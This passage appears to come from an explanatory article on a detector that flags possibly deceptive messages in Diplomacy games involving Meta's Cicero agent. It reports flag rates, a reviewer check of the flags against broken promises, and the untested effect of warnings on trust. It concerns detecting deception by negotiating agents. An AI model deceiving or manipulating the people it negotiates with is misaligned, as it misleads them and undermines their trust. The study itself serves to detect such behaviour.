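Honest requests can also have a large edge. Cicero chooses what to propose using almost the same calculation as the edge, so even its sincere proposals would tend to score high. Whether such a request deserves a warning depends mostly on what the recipient could lose.

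In Meta's larger collection of games, the system flagged 1.4% of messages. Nobody had marked lies in these games, so reviewers compared the senders' promises with the orders they submitted, and judged 73% of the flags correct. This test counts any broken promise, even if the player meant it and later changed their mind. Broken promises may be more useful to predict than lies for a player deciding whether to leave Burgundy empty. The researchers have not yet tried the warnings in live games, where they might also make players distrust honest allies.
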